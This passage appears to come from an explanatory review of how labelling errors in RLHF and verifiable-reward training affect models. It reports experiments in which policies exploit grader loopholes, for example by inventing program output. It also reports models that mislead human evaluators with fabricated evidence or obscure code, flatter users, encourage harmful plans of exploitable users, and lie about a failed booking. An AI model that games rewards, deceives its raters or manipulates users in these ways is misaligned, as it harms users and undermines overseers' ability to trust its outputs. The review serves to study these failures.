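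A coin flip decided whether each label moved up or down. A shift of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can never reverse a preference. These were mild random errors, and the experiment didn't include a rater who always leans the same way. Replacing labels with random ones did more damage, lowering accuracy to 80.4% when a quarter were random and 75.7% when half were. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only their own loss under these conditions, so the results don't show that it handles errors better than other losses.

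### Errors that follow a pattern

Bukharin and colleagues also tested a much more damaging kind of error in experiments with simulated robots. They flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in quality, as if raters got only the most obvious cases wrong. In HalfCheetah, a running task, an agent from ordinary training with 6% of the labels flipped this way still earned 94% of the return (the total reward in an episode) of an agent trained on the true reward. With about 25% flipped, it earned 9%, and R3M raised this only to 21%. Random flips at the same rate would still have favoured better behaviour, but here the reward model learned the most important differences the wrong way round.

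Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared more kinds of patterned errors. They used RIME, a method that removes or reverses labels that strongly conflict with the reward model's predictions. Its designers had tested it on random flips. The table shows the average return in three simulated tasks when 40% of the labels were wrong.

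| Where the wrong labels fell | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 120 | 309 | 102 |
| On pairs of similar clips | 360 | 270 | 89 |
| On pairs that differed in the force of the movements | 271 | 114 | 107 |
| On pairs the reward model was unsure about | 113 | 2 | 120 |
| On pairs that were similar and that the model was unsure about | 170 | 0 | 91 |

In HalfCheetah, the agent learned almost nothing when the errors were on pairs that the reward model scored about equally, but it could still learn when labels were flipped at random. RIME probably missed the errors on those pairs because neither label strongly contradicted the reward model's prediction. In Walker, several kinds of patterned error were easier to handle than random ones. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME could detect the errors linked to forceful movements because they shared a feature. Each average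 comes from only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

With 10% of the labels wrong, patterned errors lowered returns more than random flips did in 83% of comparisons. With 40% wrong, learning was often so poor that the type of error made less difference.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no special defence against wrong labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that RIME copes badly with patterned errors. But four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did badly in HalfCheetah and better than average in Walker and Quadruped.

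Li and colleagues also tested a rater whose errors they hadn't designed. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images, compared pictures from CartPole, a task where a cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest version chose wrongly on 46% of pairs, yet an agent trained on its choices reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when 46% of the labels were flipped at random. Most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong choice matters little. A larger version was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but its errors did more harm than random flips, with a return of −158 compared with −22. The larger versions were run only once, so it is unclear how far to trust this reversal.

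Few of the patterned errors in these experiments were exploitable. For example, when Li and colleagues linked errors to forceful movements, they reversed the label regardless of which clip was better, so an agent couldn't reliably earn a higher reward just by moving more forcefully, as it could if the rater favoured force. Min and colleagues reversed labels in favour of longer replies, which is closer to an exploitable error because a model can always write more.

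### A strong model trained on a weaker model's mistakes

Another way to get realistic errors is to let a weaker model do the labelling. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model's mistakes depend on the content of each example, so the larger model could in principle learn to predict them.

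To measure the result, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for its performance. The share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling, whereas a student that copied its supervisor exactly would have recovered none of it.

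A student with a score of one half may have avoided more or less than half of the supervisor's mistakes, depending on how often the two disagree. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the models in this example disagree on 20% of them. Per hundred questions, the student then corrected 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, copied the other 15 and made 5 new ones, for a net gain of ten. If the two disagree on only 10%, the recovered gap is still one half, but the student copied 20 of the 30 mistakes and made no new ones.

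On language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 paper, emphasises checking whether the student already knows the answer.) Results were much poorer when the student was trained as a ChatGPT reward model, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting, and concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to models that outperform their raters.

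Later theory tries to explain why the student doesn't simply copy everything. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) presents an inequality from earlier work:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. When $\epsilon$ is small, the student improves on the supervisor by at least roughly the misfit. Because a student could also disagree by making new mistakes, proofs of this kind usually assume that it can represent the correct answers, so that the parts of the supervisor's labels it fails to reproduce are mostly errors.

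*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three things from earlier studies that can keep a student from fitting its supervisor's mistakes: greater capacity than the supervisor, heavier regularisation (penalties that favour simpler solutions), and stopping training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) states that a student trained for too long can overfit to the weak labels. A developer who trains on the same human labels for many passes might therefore lose some of this protection.

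The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes also matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. If this carries over to large networks, two equally accurate groups of raters could produce quite different reward models.

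Burns and colleagues think that human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a small model. A future model will probably have learned a lot about human behaviour, while the students in their experiments may have had no ready-made way to represent a GPT-2-level model's mistakes. In the earlier bit count, the extra complexity $K$ of copying the supervisor may have been large in these experiments, but it could be small for a model with human raters. The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining data already contained many examples of people doing the tasks well. Both points suggest that the experiments underestimate how readily a strong model would learn its human raters' mistakes.

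## Experiments that vary false positives and false negatives in reinforcement learning

To measure how labelling errors affect a policy, researchers need to know which of its outputs are good. They rarely know this when people judge helpfulness, but they do for arithmetic and, with good tests, for programming. For these tasks, they can take an accurate automatic grader, make it wrongly approve or reject a chosen share of outputs during training, and measure the policy's progress with the unaltered grader. This lets them set the rates of false positives and false negatives separately and track both as the policy changes.

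Most of these experiments use GRPO, which takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group therefore has no effect on training.

### Random errors at different values of J

Rad and colleagues predicted that the Youden index $J$ sets the speed and direction of learning. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

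| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The gains are roughly proportional to $J$. With $J = 0.7$ the model gained 73% as much as with perfect rewards, and the two runs with $J = 0.3$ gained 31% as much on average. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment supports the prediction about speed but can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues think that failing models may have written answers over the length limit, which would have added false negatives because the software scored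 such answers as zero.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives cost 1.4 points more than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. For random errors, though, their own equation suggests that this depends on how often the policy succeeds. If few answers are right and the grader rejects most of those, nearly all rewards are zero. Their standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it makes the updates larger. At a success rate of 13%, the equation gives the run with only false negatives 2.3 times the initial speed of the run with only false positives. Above a success rate of 50%, it favours the run with only false positives. (The equation is a rough guide here. It also predicts that the run with $J = 0.7$ would start no faster than the run with only false negatives, yet that run gained much more.)

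### Flipping whole questions or single answers

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. They reversed the grader's verdict on every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, $J$ is zero and training failed.

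The model may be less tolerant of errors than the small loss at 40% suggests. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored whether the answers were correct and rewarded the model only for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the solutions became so long that the software cut them off. Correct rewards therefore added less than six points to that peak, and reversing them for 40% of questions removed about two thirds of that gain.

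Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen model even with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note in their survey that its training collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. A positive $J$ therefore does not guarantee success when the model starts out weak at the task.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reversing single answers did more harm than reversing whole groups, whereas Lv and colleagues expected it to do little harm because it would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. With 10% errors, the final score was 88.3% when they reversed whole groups, 86.3% when they reversed single answers and 85.2% when they reversed single test results, compared with 88.4% without errors. The scores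 for single answers and single test results come from only two runs each, but whole-group errors also did less harm in single runs with another model, GLM4 9B.

Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% of updates push in the right direction and 20% in the wrong one, so the average update is 60% of its proper size. Errors on single answers can also create differences where none exist. Suppose all eight answers in a group are good. Reversing the whole group gives all eight a reward of zero, so the group still produces no update. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, there is a 57% chance that at least one will be. When exactly one is, its advantage is −2.6 and each of the others gets +0.4. The resulting updates cancel out over many groups, but they add noise, especially late in training,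 when most groups would otherwise produce no update.

Averaged over two late evaluations, the loss from reversing whole groups stayed within one point for error rates up to 20% and was about two points at 30%. At 40% the score fell substantially. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a safe error rate. They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so every problem received mostly correct rewards over the course of training, whereas a wrong human label stays wrong each time the developer reuses it.

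They also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design couldn't show which kind of error was worse because it made each kind for a whole group of answers at once. If the grader rejects every good answer in a group, all the rewards are zero, and if it approves every bad answer, all the rewards are one. Either way, the group produces no update, so swapping the two error rates doesn't change the advantages.

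### Answer keys that are wrong every time

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that this kind of training tolerates errors well. They re-examined a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained a model on answer keys that were all meant to be wrong and found that it scored within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Of the first 20 of these keys that Zhu and Kang inspected, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. They then checked the keys more fully with GPT-5 Pro, a second AI judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of them.

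They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower across three groups of maths tests than when trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so the drop at 10% could be due to chance, but the drops at high error rates are too large for that.

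The wrong keys in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, which made them easy to match. During training, the model earned on average 149% more reward with these keys than with correct ones. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key "active" if the policy can produce the key's answer, and "inactive" otherwise. An active key gives a wrong answer a positive advantage. With an inactive key, the grader rejects every answer in the group, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

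Even wasted questions make training less effective. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems, and its average score on six maths tests was 44.5% when 10% of the answer keys were inactive and 36.1% when half were. In another run where half the keys were wrong, the accuracy of the model's most common answers at first rose about as quickly on the mislabelled problems as on the rest, presumably because methods it learned from the correctly labelled problems also worked on the others. Later in training, progress on the mislabelled problems fell behind.

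However, inactive keys may sometimes do harm by themselves. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Few answers would match such keys, but dividing by the standard deviation may give those few a large effect on training. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size, so training strongly rewards a lucky guess.

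Training only on the model's own mistakes makes $J$ negative, because the grader rejects every correct answer and approves some wrong ones. Yet it didn't cause the collapse that Rad and colleagues saw, probably because each answer key was wrong in a different way. The policy could learn a wrong answer to one question without learning a pattern that would ruin its answers to others.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

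In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on what the policy writes. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and generated new questions throughout. Since they could compute every answer, they knew both error rates at every step. Both models began at around 20% accuracy. The table shows their final accuracy on 500 new questions.

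| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
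| Approves any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Neither kind of random error was consistently worse. At the same $J$ of 0.5, false positives cost Qwen3 more, and false negatives cost OLMo3 more. The difference between the two kinds was much larger for systematic errors. Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning, because the policy could change its layout and still had to get the sum right to earn a reward. (OLMo3 was nine points behind in one of the two layout experiments, so in that case the delay had a lasting cost within 500 steps.)

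Egashira and colleagues went further, using a grader that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rate soon fell as Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo3, still writing in English, learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned to do the sums. But a policy can't avoid false negatives if the grader rejects every answer on some topic, and training on that topic then teaches it nothing.

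False positives let the policy earn rewards without getting the sum right. When the grader accepted any answer within a set margin of the right one, its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with a perfect grader.

Models trained with "Certainly" learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Those trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. For the sum above, one model invented an output of about −33.05, when the right answer is 79.637. The grader approved this every time, so training reinforced the made-up output along with the word, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

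### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which triggers would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage output $y$ would have with a perfect grader. As a made-up example, suppose half of all answers are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 60% of the answers containing "Certainly" are right, the conditional advantage of "Certainly" is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and if 40% of those containing "python" are right, the conditional advantage of "python" is −0.2.

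They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
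| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread whether they were common or rare at first, because they were part of approaches that often gave the right answer. Accuracy then levelled off, because the model earned the full reward even when it made mistakes. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common ones caused a collapse and the rare ones died out. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeatedly copying its instructions and never gave an answer.

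The last two phrases in the table had almost the same conditional advantage, but one model reached 89% accuracy and the other 2%. The grader approved every output containing either phrase, but correct answers also earned the full reward, so including the phrase raised the reward by less as the model got better at the task. A rare phrase may not have time to spread before correct answers become common.

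The initial error rate does little to predict these results. Since "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, the grader at first approved no more than about 15% of wrong answers, and $J$ was about 0.85. Random errors with a lower $J$ of 0.5 still left the same model with an accuracy of 80% or more. In the English-language experiment, the initial error rate was far worse, but the errors only delayed learning. In both the "reason step by" and English-language experiments, the error rate changed because the policy's outputs changed.

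Even a strict improvement in the grader's initial accuracy can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on one side only. This reduced false positives at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo3. The one-sided errors probably pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently, whereas errors on both sides had kept its answers centred on the right value.

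The initial rate also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the loophole had no effect on it. It also ended up lower than the base models when "Certainly" was the trigger.

A trigger that sometimes fails can still do harm, but it does less if it fails often. When "python" brought approval only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen3's accuracy fell at first, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. At that rate, a made-up program output earns a reward about half the time, so a model that gets more than half of its sums right earns more by doing the arithmetic.

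The main results held up in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But Egashira and colleagues introduced all the errors themselves and used a single task whose answers are easy to check.

### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi find that sorting errors by type resolves most of the apparent contradictions between studies. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors tied to particular questions, such as wrong answer keys, lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or destroy learning, even if they are rare at first.

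By this account, the results of Plesner and colleagues and of Zhu and Kang conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues redrew random errors throughout training, while Zhu and Kang used permanently wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes. At low error rates, the results hardly conflict anyway. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys is well within the uncertainty that Plesner and colleagues report for similar rates.

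Random errors lowered scores more in the trials in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for drift. The drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and task. Part of it may have come from leaving out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, since restoring that limit recovered about six points.

The survey also covers flaws that researchers did not introduce deliberately. One AI judge tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced their test programs with AI graders. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the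 policy's true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the grader's own scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the true score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with real tests. They ran each of these experiments only once.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen much of that test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains, but a high score on MATH-500 after training on mostly incorrect rewards is weak evidence that the model learned from the few correct ones.

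### What carries over to human raters

Two of these experiments used labels from people. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people wrote database queries to match questions in plain English, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected these errors and trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to correct for random errors didn't reliably help, which would be expected if the human mistakes depended on the question. A program graded the models' answers using the labels as reference answers, so the policy had little chance to learn what would mislead a person.

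The other experiment is closer to RLHF. Lv and colleagues trained reward models on about 38,500 human comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, stopping at different points to get models that predicted the human choice 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. They used each one to train a policy, and GPT-4o compared the policies' replies to 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate only 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% model, but 25 points higher against the one trained with the 65% model. The less accurate reward models also gave good and bad replies more similar scores, which may account for some of the difference. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so a reward model was counted as correct when it repeated any mistakes the raters shared.

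The error rates at which training failed in these experiments don't transfer to human feedback. They depend on the model, the task and the length of training, and several experiments left out RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Researchers also can't set the false positive and false negative rates separately when raters compare replies.

A policy should also have to stumble on human raters' errors before it can exploit them, because this requirement doesn't depend on who or what does the grading. Human raters' known weaknesses look easy to find, since long, confident and flattering replies are already common in the outputs of most chatbots, whereas "python" was an unusual thing to write in an arithmetic exercise. Experiments that plant biases in AI judges give some idea of how quickly policies exploit such errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited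 six of eight planted biases within 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

Conditional advantage suggests how bad the result might be. If confident replies are right more often than hesitant ones, rewarding confidence should make accuracy level off rather than collapse, at least at first. The comparison with "python" at 50% is mildly reassuring, because appealing to a rater's bias rarely guarantees a reward. A reward model averages over many raters, so a bias that sways only some of them may not make a bad reply score higher than a good one, though it still could on questions the policy can't answer well.

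Human raters can also change their minds, unlike the graders in these experiments. They would soon notice if every reply opened with "Certainly" or was empty, and a developer could then correct the instructions and collect new labels. They are much less likely to notice an error they can't check.

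## Evidence from real raters, real users and deployed systems

When people can't check an answer, training on their approval might teach a model to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's work before and after training. People approved more wrong answers afterwards, but a later reanalysis found flaws in the training that probably explain part of the result. Studies of real users and deployed chatbots are more realistic, but nobody knows which approvals in them were mistakes, and developers often change several things at once.

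### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of people working under a time limit, and any difference between the two is a labelling error. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for those people, such as a reward model. The policy trains only on the substitute's reward, so it can mislead people only if what it learns from the substitute also works on them.

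In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a story, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, experienced readers who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

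Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on earlier evaluators' ratings of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

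| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approvals didn't reflect better work. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which rules out harder questions as an explanation.

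After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin flip. With the general reward, about half the answers were right both before and after training, so $J$ is roughly one minus twice the error rate. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. New labels from the same people would have given a developer very little information for repairing the reward model.

The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained models as with the earlier versions. Readers used their full three minutes for both, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

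As a control, Wen and colleagues trained on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### Flaws in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward and found two problems in the code. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the policy saw only the first few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could only judge how plausible an argument sounded.

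The policy was therefore unlikely to earn a reward by being right and, as in the earlier bluffing example, could gain more by being persuasive. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that accepts longer inputs, gave it and the reward model the full text, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose, so the missing text may not explain the whole original result.

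Wen and colleagues said the missing information was intentional, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Much real rating work does have this limit, but their paper presents the training as a standard pipeline and doesn't mention the shortened texts. In the control run, training on the oracle reward improved correctness, which suggests that the policy could learn something from the shortened texts.

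Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether their repaired model's wrong answers would fool people more often. If the false positive rate still rose from 47% to 70%, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved would fall from about 24% (51% wrong × 47% approved) to about 20% (28% wrong × 70% approved). People could therefore approve a larger share of the model's wrong answers but fewer wrong answers in total.

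The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training. The policy learned to exploit a reward that approved any program passing two easy tests, and its programs also fooled people who wrote their own easy tests. But Wen and colleagues built that weakness into the reward by copying the evaluators' habits, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a reward model would learn it from human labels.

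*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of replies received an evaluator's top rating after RLHF, up 48% from before. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 4.1%. Approval and misleading language rose together, but this doesn't show that evaluators approved the replies because they were misleading.

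### Do raters prefer agreement?

Flattery is an easier way to win approval than fabricating evidence, because a model only has to know what the user thinks. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred flattery, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset examined in several audits above. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant.

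These features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, so they were rewarding both honesty and agreement.

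Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, to choose between a reply that corrected a common misconception and one that convincingly endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each false reply from 4,096 attempts using another reward model's scores.

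Training on a preference for sycophantic replies doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, two measures rose, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

However, a reply that agrees with the user isn't always worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. On a sample of 299 replies, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how often the chosen reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

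| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is correct labelling, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

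The preference for replies that agree with invalid claims was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to act as users, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries for a project on diverse values. People may be worse at judging agreement when the opinion is their own, but the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the replies.

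Sycophancy in a chatbot is not, by itself, evidence of errors in its training labels, because other causes can produce it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

### Exploiting a small share of users

A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, but it can adapt to a user based on that user's messages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who asked for advice or help and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down.

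They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and alternated between collecting feedback and training on it. When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted approval for it. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell the user the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

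Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable share fell.

This result fits the earlier argument that rarity delays an exploit without limiting it. It also shows that a policy can discover such behaviour through ordinary random sampling, even when the starting model almost never behaves this way.

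Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change at all when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even at 75% of the training mix. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

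The 2% was an experimental setting, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The simulated users' descriptions also hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. The targeting still appeared when the researchers left out the explicit hints, but real people may reveal less about themselves and reward bad advice less consistently. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of cost and ethical problems.

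### Training on users' hearts

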